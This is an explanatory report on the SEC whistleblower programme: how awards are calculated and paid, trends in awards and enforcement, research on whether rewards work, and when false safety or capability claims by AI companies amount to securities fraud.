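Commissioners disagreed about whether the SEC could lower the largest awards because of their size. In 2018 the SEC proposed a special process for reviewing some awards above $30 million. It dropped the proposal in 2020 but said that it already had discretion to consider the dollar amount. Commissioner Lee (2020) pointed out that this contradicted the 2018 proposal, which had described a blameless whistleblower whose award could range from $80 million at 10 percent to $240 million at 30 percent, and had concluded that under the existing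 rules the SEC would almost certainly have to pay at or near the maximum. Since 2022, the SEC may consider the dollar amount only when raising an award.

### Three invented AI companies

Suppose a start-up tells investors that its medical chatbot passed a clinical trial that never took place. The SEC orders it to pay $900,000, and it pays in full. The engineer who reported the lie gets nothing, because the sanctions do not exceed $1 million. If the SEC then orders the founder to pay $300,000 in a linked case, the total reaches $1.2 million. Once the SEC has collected the full amount, the engineer can expect $360,000 under the presumption.

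In a second example, a company exaggerates how many customers use its coding assistant, and the SEC orders and collects $2 million. A data analyst who reported promptly, helped the investigators and took no part in the deception can expect 30 percent, or $600,000. If the analyst had waited three years without a good reason, the SEC could choose any amount from $200,000 to $600,000.

The third company has reported false revenue from its AI products. The SEC orders it to pay $40 million and has collected $25 million so far. Thirty percent of that is $7.5 million, which is too large for the presumption to apply, so the award lies between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. At 20 percent, the whistleblower would receive $5 million now and another $3 million if the SEC collected the remaining $15 million. If two colleagues had reported separately and the SEC awarded them 14 and 6 percent, their first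 payments would be $3.5 million and $1.5 million.

| Sanctions ordered | Sanctions collected | Does the presumption apply? | Total award |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 million | $0.9 million | No, the case is below the threshold | Nothing |
| $2 million | $2 million | Yes, for a prompt and blameless whistleblower who gave real help | $600,000 |
| $40 million | $25 million | No, 30 percent exceeds $5 million | $2.5 million to $7.5 million |

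The whistleblower does not keep all of this money. Bacon had earlier won $1.6 million from the Justice Department, the most that a separate banking law allows, but kept substantially less after lawyers' fees and taxes, according to American Banker.

### When the SEC has collected nothing

An award is a percentage of the money collected, so the whistleblower is paid nothing until some money comes in. For this reason, the SEC made no payment on one of its fiscal 2025 awards. According to Outten & Golden, a company's former chief compliance officer won the full 30 percent in June 2026, after qualifying under the exception for preventing substantial financial harm. The officer received no immediate payment because the SEC had not yet collected any of the sanctions.

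That award also covered sanctions not yet collected, so the officer will be paid if that money is collected. The risk that it never will be seems greatest at a start-up. A company that spent its investors' money on computing power and then collapsed may owe a large penalty and have almost nothing left to pay it.

### The Investor Protection Fund

The SEC pays whistleblowers from the Investor Protection Fund, a US Treasury account that Congress created in the same law as the awards. The awards therefore do not reduce the money returned to harmed investors. If the SEC collected $25 million from the third company and returned all of it to investors, the whistleblower's $5 million would still come from the Fund.

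The Fund's money comes from sanctions the SEC has collected but not distributed to victims, plus interest. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC stops adding newly collected sanctions of this kind while the balance is above $300 million. Congress does not have to approve money for the Fund each year. The Treasury bears most of the cost because it would otherwise generally keep the undistributed sanctions.

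The SEC is not allowed to consider the Fund's balance when it sets an award, so a low balance does not reduce a whistleblower's percentage. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers $170.2 million from the Fund, much of it for awards from earlier years, and the balance fell from $361.8 million to $318.5 million.

If the Fund cannot cover an award, the shortfall is by law paid from sanctions collected in the whistleblower's own case. Congress did not expressly exempt money intended for victims, so paying a whistleblower could in principle leave less for them. Only an exceptionally large award would cause this. The largest so far, $279 million, would have used most but not all of the Fund's balance at the end of fiscal 2025.

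## How much does the programme pay, and does paying whistleblowers work?

In fiscal year 2026 the SEC awarded just over $158 million to 65 whistleblowers. That was more than double the previous year's total, but about a quarter of what it awarded in fiscal 2023. The 2026 figures come from the SEC's annual report of 16 November, which Smoak thought gave few details.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average per person |
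|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards raise these averages. The record $279 million award went to one person in May 2023 and made up nearly half of that year's total. Without it, the 2023 average was $4.8 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) ranked 2024 as the programme's third-highest year, but two people split about $98 million of that year's awards, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The other 45 averaged $3.5 million. In 2026 one person received $50 million, and the other 64 averaged $1.7 million. Even without these largest awards, the average has therefore fallen since 2023.

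### A record low in August 2026?

By August 2026, the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people that year, and two further orders had not disclosed an amount. The disclosed awards averaged about $3.5 million, nearly three times the 2025 average. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) wrongly reported that month that the average had never been smaller, because it compared a median for 2026, calculated without the largest awards, with means for the earlier years. A single $50 million award greatly raises a mean but hardly changes a median, the middle value in a ranked list.

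In Wang's figures, three of the 25 recipients received nearly 90 percent of the SEC's money, and 14 received less than $500,000 each.

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims that it decided between October and December 2025, the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Only one other fiscal year since 2016 had opened with a quarter without awards, and the SEC had awarded over $15.8 million in the same quarter a year earlier. But a government shutdown took up nearly half of the quarter, and awards recovered later in the year. Roughly 40 of the year's 65 recipients won their awards after Wang's count, in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year. SEC staff had also recommended 82 awards during fiscal 2025, so some of these later awards were probably already in progress.

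The SEC's awards are easy to confuse with those of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives and runs a similar but separate programme. *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reports that the CFTC made 15 awards in September 2026, which coincidentally also came to just over $158 million.

### Money awarded and money paid out

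The SEC paid out $170.2 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it awarded that year, because much of the money went to people with older awards. According to the SEC, the amount it owed on awards fell by about $105 million during the year. Subtracting that from the payments leaves about $65 million, close to the value of the year's new awards. Payments were fairly high in 2025, but Whistleblower Network News calculated that new awards were the lowest since 2017.

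### How many people send tips?

Two people send the SEC thousands of tips a year, so tip counts also need adjusting for them. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, separated their tips from everyone else's for 2023 and 2024, and the SEC's report allows the same calculation for 2025.

| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
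|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | About 7,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | About 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The total number of tips rose by nearly 40 percent in 2024 and by only 8 percent in 2025. Excluding the two prolific filers, it did not grow in 2024 and rose by about a third in 2025. Awards were falling during that rise, so smaller awards had not yet deterred a noticeable number of people from filing.

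Orrick (2026) reports a much higher figure for 2025, 53,753, which covers all tips, complaints and referrals, not just those from whistleblowers.

Most awards result from tips made in earlier years, and many tips come from people who never claim an award, so dividing the 48 awards of 2025 by that year's 15,000 other tips would not give a tipster's chance of success.

### Fewer enforcement actions

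Whistleblowers can earn awards only if the SEC brings cases, and it is bringing fewer. In November, the SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions and $1.095 billion in ordered monetary relief for fiscal 2026. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, compared these figures with those from the previous two years.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Relief ordered | Relief after adjustment | Returned to investors |
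|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $8.2 billion | Not given | $345 million |
| 2025 | 456 | $17.9 billion | $2.7 billion | $262 million |
| 2026 | 348 | $1.095 billion | $860 million | $731 million |

The adjusted figures leave out money that defendants did not have to pay because a court or the SEC treated it as already covered, usually in another case. For 2025, they also leave out some other judgments. By these figures, the relief ordered fell by about two thirds between 2025 and 2026.

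If the SEC collected the whole $860 million from 2026 and whistleblowers earned the maximum 30 percent in every case, their awards would total $258 million, about what the SEC awarded in 2024. The real total will almost certainly be much lower, because many cases involve no whistleblower, some fall below the $1 million threshold and some defendants cannot pay. Awards for related actions could add to it. The presumption of 30 percent will reduce the decline slightly, since it covers smaller cases, but it won't help someone whose tip would have led to a case in a busier year and now leads to none.

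The recent fall in enforcement will take time to affect awards. It probably explains little of the fall in awards so far, because the awards of 2025 and 2026 came mostly from cases that the SEC had brought earlier.

The SEC's leaders reject case counts and dollar totals as measures of success. When the SEC (2026) published its 2025 results in April, it accused its previous leadership of using resources to "pursue media headlines and run up numbers". Its main example was 95 actions, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that had failed to keep records of staff messages. The SEC said it had found no direct harm to investors in these cases. It said it was now concentrating on fraud, and that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in November that enforcement actions and financial remedies were "not the only or most telling measures".

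The totals can mislead, as the $17.9 billion for 2025 shows. Most of the record-keeping cases probably came from the SEC's own sweep of the industry, and if so, whistleblowers lose little when the SEC drops them. The $731 million returned to investors in 2026 is also a benefit, though much of it probably came from older cases. But none of this changes a whistleblower's position, because the award still depends on the money collected. The SEC charged at least one individual in two thirds of its standalone actions in 2026. That may deter people from fraud, but individuals can usually pay much less than companies. WilmerHale expects enforcement to pick up because the SEC's leaders regard the past year as a starting point, not the new normal.

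### Do rewards bring in information?

Paying whistleblowers can give the authorities information they would otherwise have missed, and it can deter managers who fear that someone will report them. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*, the SEC collected almost $5 billion in sanctions in the programme's first ten years and awarded more than $1.1 billion to 214 people. These totals don't prove either effect, because some of the frauds behind those sanctions would have come to light anyway, and nobody can count the frauds that managers decided not to commit.

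In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed about 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). The employees' share is far below the 54.1 percent for whistleblower tips that Markopolos quoted to the Senate, but still large for people who had little to gain. In health care, where whistleblowers could already earn rewards, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Money may well explain the gap, but health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the number of cases was small.

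The health care rewards came from the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the case recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used this law for a stronger test. They studied more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three federal appeals court rulings made suing more rewarding in some parts of the country, by giving whistleblowers more power to negotiate settlements or by raising the possible damages or penalties. The researchers compared the change in those areas with the change over the same period in areas where the rulings did not apply.

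Whistleblowers in the affected areas filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department's investigations became 36.5 percent longer on average, it joined about 3 percent more of the cases, and about 3 percent more ended in a settlement. This suggests that the extra suits were not mostly worthless, since the department would probably have dismissed worthless suits quickly. A longer investigation is only a rough sign of quality, because a confusing complaint may also take a long time to sort out, but the rise in settlements also suggests that the suits had merit. Because the three rulings came at different times, a single national trend is unlikely to explain the results.

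It is less certain how far this applies to the SEC. A False Claims Act whistleblower brings a lawsuit and can continue it without the government, while someone who files a TCR depends on SEC staff to take it up. Still, the study makes it plausible that people respond to the size of a reward, not just to its existence.

### Do rewards make up for the cost of reporting?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 17 employees who blew the whistle. According to Dey and colleagues, 82 percent of them lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Dey and colleagues studied many more cases, and the whistleblower reported no retaliation in only 21 percent of them. Employers fired the whistleblower in more than a third, and harassment, threats and demotions were also common. The larger study's figures come from what whistleblowers said in their own lawsuits, so they may overstate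 retaliation.

The researchers also used public records to compare whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender, a similar age and a similar job at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000 before tax and lawyers' fees, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years.

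This is more encouraging than the phrase "career suicide" in the Senate's report, but the income figures are indirect, because they are the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would show no loss. The average reward also doesn't show that some people got nothing, and it would look small to an AI engineer with high pay and valuable shares at stake.

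### Does the SEC's programme deter fraud?

The effect of the SEC's programme is hard to isolate, because it began for all US public companies at almost the same time and soon after a financial crisis. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that were already exposed to a state False Claims Act with companies that were not. Some states had such laws, which could reward a whistleblower for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Exposed companies already had reason to fear a paid whistleblower, so the federal programme should have changed their behaviour less.

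Undetected fraud can't be observed directly, so Berger and Lee used the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is to have manipulated them. The study covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth. After the SEC's programme began, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others, with no measurable change in audit fees.

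These are relative reductions, and the absolute effect is smaller. Berger and Lee combined 17 percent, the middle of their range, with a rough estimate by Dyck and colleagues that 11.2 percent of large public companies are engaged in fraud. On those figures, the programme prevents fraud at about 1.9 percent of large public companies. By the same calculation, the yearly saving is 0.29 percent of the companies' market value, which would be far more than the SEC has ever awarded in a year. But the calculation depends on two uncertain estimates, and Berger and Lee did not assess the programme's costs.

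The F-score is the weakest part of the evidence. Fraud that leaves the accounts looking normal would not raise it, and a lower score may partly reflect more cautious bookkeeping. The companies the state funds had invested in may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu reached a similar conclusion by studying accruals, the entries a company makes when it records income or costs before cash changes hands. A company can make its results look better by recording a sale too early, so accruals that are unusual for its circumstances are a warning sign. Among US public companies between 2006 and 2014, these abnormal accruals fell by about 11 percent after the programme began (*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

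The earlier years include the financial crisis, so a before-and-after comparison alone would prove little. Wiedman and Zhu also found that the reduction was significantly greater in the United States than in Canada, and that there was no significant reduction among health care companies, whose whistleblowers could already be paid under the False Claims Act. Some other change in US regulation could still explain these results, but only if it had little or no effect on health care companies.

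The two studies agree well enough to make some deterrent effect likely. But both concern accounting at public companies, so they are weak evidence on whether awards deter a private AI start-up from exaggerating what its model can do. Their data also end in 2014, before the SEC made its largest awards and before awards fell.

That fall could weaken the deterrent. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that large awards are the key to attracting senior executives. Kohn's law firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in large awards, but independent research offers some support for his argument. Berger and Lee found that the state laws deterred more fraud where whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives. Neither they nor Dey and colleagues tested whether executives in particular need larger awards to come forward.

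### Does money attract bad tips?

Critics expect rewards to produce many weak or malicious complaints, but in the 2021 results of the False Claims Act research, quality did not fall when rewards rose. An earlier version, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), gave the critics some support, since only 30 percent of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. The 2021 comparison is a better test, because a low overall success rate does not show that money is the cause. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* goes further and calls the criticism unfounded, but it comes from Kohn's own firm, so the academic evidence deserves more weight.

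The SEC receives a great many tips that lead nowhere, and each takes up some staff time that could have gone to a better one. Its power to bar people for frivolous award claims does not stop anyone from filing endless tips without claiming an award.

Rewards may also encourage people to wait. In an experiment with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that awareness of the Dodd-Frank awards appeared to increase participants' intention to delay reporting. Waiting could seem profitable if a larger fraud brings a larger award. In follow-up interviews, people were also unsure whether the $1 million threshold referred to the size of the fraud or of the sanctions, even with the law in front of them. The experiment measured stated intentions in an invented case, not actual behaviour, but the SEC has reduced awards for late reporting, which shows that delay does happen in practice.

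### Do employees stop telling their employers?

Companies had warned that the programme would undermine internal reporting. Dey and colleagues found that the share of False Claims Act whistleblowers who had first complained internally did not fall when rewards increased. About half had complained internally, according to the 2019 version of the paper, and those at companies with weaker governance were less likely to. Whistleblowers said their employers had mostly ignored the problem and had opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases.

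The researchers could see only complaints that ended in a lawsuit. If higher rewards led people to sue over problems the company would otherwise have fixed quietly, the study could miss part of the harm that companies fear.

Companies seem to have responded by improving their internal systems. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, they disclosed fewer weaknesses in their internal compliance programmes, including ethics hotlines, after the SEC's rules took effect, though they may have become less willing to admit such weaknesses. But among 224 companies whose internal reporting systems had been rated beforehand, abnormal accruals fell most where those systems had been poor, as one would expect if the threat of an outside report made up for a bad hotline. An earlier study by Wiedman and two colleagues found that the companies that had lobbied against the programme, warning that it would damage internal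 reporting, had significantly weaker internal compliance systems than those that had not.

Internal and external reports can also complement each other. According to Chicago Booth, a former surgeon in Brazil reportedly sent the medical device maker Zimmer Biomet an anonymous tip about kickbacks, then told the SEC. The company paid a $30 million penalty, and the whistleblower received $4.5 million.

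### Secrecy and specialist lawyers

The SEC blacks out details in its award orders, which protects whistleblowers' identities but makes it hard to check whether it treats similar whistleblowers alike. Someone deciding whether to come forward cannot look up what the SEC paid for comparable help. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Chicago Booth concluded that the programme "often ignores its own rules" and "shields much of its work from the public".

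The SEC could avoid some of this secrecy. In 2020 it published how many of its past awards had been at or near the maximum, without revealing anyone's identity. It could publish the same figures every year, along with the number of claims it refused on each ground.

The Bloomberg investigation also found that the programme had been lucrative for law firms that hired former SEC officials. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) quotes one of them, Sean McKessy, who was the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and is now a partner at the firm. The lawyers' share comes out of the whistleblower's award, so it costs harmed investors nothing, but it reduces the incentive that Congress meant to create. A lawyer who gets paid only if the client wins has good reason to turn away weak cases and present strong ones clearly, which saves the SEC work. The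 more serious concern is that a former official's name on a tip may get it read sooner, and a whistleblower without such a lawyer could then lose an award to someone with no better evidence. The SEC publishes too little for outsiders to tell whether this happens.

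## When is misconduct at an AI company a securities violation?

The SEC pays awards only for cases it wins under securities law, and most of what worries people about AI companies does not break that law directly. The usual violation is fraud, in which a company or its executives mislead the people who buy or sell its shares.

### What the SEC has to prove

The SEC brings most fraud cases under two provisions. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers fraud in offering or selling securities. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, together with the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers fraud in connection with any purchase or sale. If the case is about what a company told investors, the SEC normally has to prove four things:

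- The statement was false, or misleading because of what it left out.
- It was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important when deciding whether to invest.
- The speaker had the required state of mind.
- The speaker made it in connection with the offer, purchase or sale of a security.

The required state of mind depends on the provision. Under Section 10(b), the speaker must have intended to deceive or been reckless about the truth, a state of mind lawyers call scienter. Two of the three parts of Section 17(a) require only negligence, so an executive who should have checked a claim and didn't can be liable without having lied. The SEC does not have to show that any investor believed the statement or lost money because of it, though investors who sue for fraud generally have to show both.

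Both provisions also bind private companies. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's briefing on AI cases, calls the blood-testing company Theranos the best-known example. Theranos raised more than $700 million by claiming that its analyser could run a broad range of tests on a few drops of blood. The SEC alleged in 2018 that the device could perform only a few tests and that the company ran most samples on modified commercial machines. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled without admitting the allegations. She paid a $500,000 penalty, gave up voting control and 18.9 million shares, and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director.

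### Vague claims and testable claims

A company can say many flattering things about itself without risking a fraud case. Courts treat general boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable investor would rely on, and are reluctant to call an honest opinion false. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes how three courts applied these ideas to claims about AI. Investors brought all three cases, but the SEC, too, must prove that a statement was false and material.

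In a case against General Motors and its self-driving car unit, Cruise, the court dismissed complaints about the phrase "fully driverless" but let complaints about "Level 4 autonomy" go ahead, although the two phrases mean much the same thing. An engineering standard defines Level 4, and the court could not tell at that early stage whether the cars met it. Another court dismissed a case against the software company GitLab, partly because GitLab had introduced its claims with words like "we believe". Three former employees had described performance gaps in its AI products, but none had identified a feature that fell short.

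Tesla also won, in a federal appeals court. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that people drive more safely with Tesla's technology, not that the technology drives more safely than people. Tesla had also warned investors that the technology was complex and still changing, which made it harder to infer fraud from missed deadlines.

By the same reasoning, an AI company makes a claim the SEC could prove false when it says it tested every model before release to see whether it could help with biological weapons, but probably not when it says it "cares deeply about safety."

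### False claims about AI

The SEC has brought several cases over "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating what a company's AI does. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had advertised AI abilities they did not have. Later that year it accused the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, of inventing results for an AI product that supposedly detected fake ad views. Kubient had used the claims to sell shares to the public. The executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

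The case closest to a trial concerns Nate, a private company that collapsed in 2023. Its shopping app was supposed to complete online purchases by itself. The founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million and told investors the app succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time without human help. According to the SEC and federal prosecutors, the true rate of automation was "effectively zero", and contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed this and had staff process investors' orders first so that the app seemed to work smoothly.

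The SEC and prosecutors both charged Saniger in April 2025, with the SEC suing under both Section 17(a) and Section 10(b). He pleaded not guilty in the criminal case. When Quinn Emanuel described the cases in mid-2026, both were still at an early stage and neither court had decided whether the claims were fraudulent. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for 5 November. The SEC's case had moved more slowly because the agency first had to serve papers on him in Spain.

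A smaller case shows that the SEC can act without alleging intent to deceive. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) announced a settlement on 26 August with a start-up that had planned an online marketplace for AI models. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, roughly $1,300 each. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, valued itself at more than $200 million, and claimed 25 partnerships and a waiting list of customers. The SEC alleged that the marketplace was never commercially viable, that the valuations were the founder's own estimates, and that there was no waiting list. It accused the company and its founder only of negligence, under Section 17(a)(2), and they settled without admitting the allegations.

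| Defendant | Alleged falsehood | Money raised | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | It used AI to predict successful investments | Not applicable | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It offered expert forecasts by AI | Not applicable | $175,000 |
| Nate's founder | The app bought goods without human help | More than $40 million | Undecided in mid-2026 |
| GenesisAI and its founder | It had customers waiting and a basis for its projections | More than $5.3 million | About $109,000, subject to court approval |

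None of the three settlements in the table comes near the $1 million threshold, so a whistleblower who exposed any of these companies would have received no award. The $500,000 penalty for Holmes would not have reached it either. The truck maker Nikola agreed to pay $125 million in 2021 over claims that included a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. If Nikola had paid in full, awards in that case could have totalled between $12.5 million and $37.5 million. Larger companies can pay more, so a false statement by a leading AI laboratory would be more likely to produce sanctions of that size than one by a failing start-up.

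### The inquiry into OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Altman returned less than two weeks later. In December the SEC subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into whether the company had misled investors. The Wall Street Journal revealed the investigation in 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*. The SEC sought internal records from current and former OpenAI officials and directors and was scrutinising Altman's internal messages.

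Some people familiar with the investigation called it a predictable response to the board's accusation. One said the SEC had not pointed to any particular statement by Altman as misleading. The outcome is unclear, because the SEC does not normally announce that it has closed an investigation without bringing charges. The investigation was separate from the later complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements.

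OpenAI was a private company at the time, but investors were buying its shares in a deal that valued it at more than $80 billion, so the SEC would probably have had little trouble connecting a false statement with a share sale. Finding a false statement would have been harder, because the board did not identify one in its accusation and an executive can mislead a board without misleading investors.

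### A laboratory that skipped its safety tests

A hypothetical AI laboratory is raising $2 billion from private investors. In its presentation, the laboratory says its newest model passed tests of whether it helps people with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the testing team ran out of time and never did the biological weapons tests.

This could well support an SEC case. Test records would show that the statement was false, and the laboratory made it to sell shares. An e-mail telling the chief executive that nobody had run the tests would be strong evidence of intent. Without one, the SEC could argue that the executive was negligent in approving the presentation without asking the testing team.

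Materiality would probably be the main dispute. The laboratory might argue that its investors cared about revenue and growth, not biological tests. The SEC would have a stronger case for materiality if major customers insisted on the tests, if skipping them exposed the laboratory to lawsuits or a ban, or if investors had asked about them. The laboratory's mention of the tests in its presentation would also count against it.

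The case would also be much weaker if the presentation had said only that the laboratory "takes a rigorous approach to testing", even though the conduct would be the same.

### A dangerous capability that a laboratory keeps quiet

A second laboratory finds that its model can break into banking systems without human help. It tells nobody outside the company and keeps selling shares privately.

Silence by itself would probably not be fraud. US law does not require companies to tell investors everything they want to know. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

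The SEC would therefore look for a half-truth. The laboratory might have told investors that its tests had found no serious risks, or warned that future models "could" become able to attack computer systems even though its current model already had that ability. The SEC would then have to show that the discovery was material, for example because the laboratory expected half its revenue to come from this model and could not safely release it.

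But executives who sell their own shares in the meantime can violate insider trading law by staying silent, because it requires them to disclose material information or not trade.

The laboratory may also have a good reason to keep the details secret, since describing the weakness in the banks' systems could help criminals exploit it, but this does not justify telling investors there is no problem.

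### A broken safety promise

A third laboratory publishes a promise not to release any model that fails a security test, and a year later it releases a model that failed.

Breaking the promise is not fraud in itself, because the laboratory may have meant it at the time. The SEC would have to prove that the laboratory never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept repeating the promise to investors after deciding to abandon it. For example, if managers approved the release in May and told investors in June that the laboratory "follows its published safety policy", the June statement is a false claim about the present, and the SEC could treat it much like the claim about the skipped tests.

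A company that changes its policy openly runs much less risk of a securities violation. Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update so far. The old version committed the company to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready. People may object to such a change, but publishing it tells investors what the company now intends to do.

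Someone who relied on a company's promise without buying shares has to sue under a different kind of law. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and later sued it, alleging that it had broken promises to remain a nonprofit and to release its models openly. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge immediately accepted the finding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken any promise. Musk said he would appeal.

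### What changes when a company lists its shares

Two of the largest AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February, listed its shares in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

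OpenAI was still private in December 2026. It had confidentially filed preliminary papers for an IPO in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). But Altman said in a September interview that it would not list in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and that he was happy to do it "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). The fraud rules apply to all three companies, but listed companies have further duties.

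The first is the registration statement, which must describe the business, its finances and the main risks of investing. A company may not sell the shares until the statement takes effect. If the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules require, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The laboratory that kept quiet about a dangerous capability would probably have to disclose the risk before a public sale if the discovery made its shares a much riskier investment.

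Once an AI company is listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its annual and quarterly reports. A materially false report can violate the reporting rules even if nobody intended to mislead.

Public companies must also maintain internal accounting controls, which are meant to keep the financial records accurate, and disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting important information to the people who write the company's reports. If a safety team had no way to tell those people about a serious incident, the SEC could argue that the company's disclosure controls were inadequate. This argument is less certain than an ordinary fraud claim because the SEC would still have to show that the reports needed that kind of information.

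### What Anthropic told its investors

Documents for investors can address AI safety directly. Anthropic announced the first public version of its registration statement on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). In it, the company warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic also updated the filing when its assessment changed. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI help with research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the first amendment to the filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In the second, on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a safety report saying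 that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anyone comparing a company's statements needs to check whether they are about the same thing before alleging a contradiction.

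Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A company that describes itself this way would find it harder to argue that its safety practices do not matter to investors. The cover also states that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy, so registration does not certify that the document is true or that the company is safe.

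In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. This criticism of emphasis would not be enough for a securities case. The SEC would have to identify a particular false statement, or a material fact whose omission made the filing misleading.

### State safety reports as evidence

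New state laws will give investigators more official statements to compare. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* how this could work under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new model no later than its release. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California's SB 53 allows 15 days).

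Suppose a developer tells New York in March that its model came close to helping users build a weapon, then tells investors in April that its tests found no serious concerns. The report to the state would be evidence that the April statement was false and that the company knew it. It would still matter whether the people who spoke to investors had seen the report. A Connecticut law partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to give their directors and officers a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk, so a director who has received the summary cannot easily claim ignorance.

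The Cruise case is a precedent. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but state and federal rules required it to tell regulators what had happened. The court compared the public statements with the regulatory record and found the differences sufficient, on both falsity and intent, for the investors' claims to proceed.

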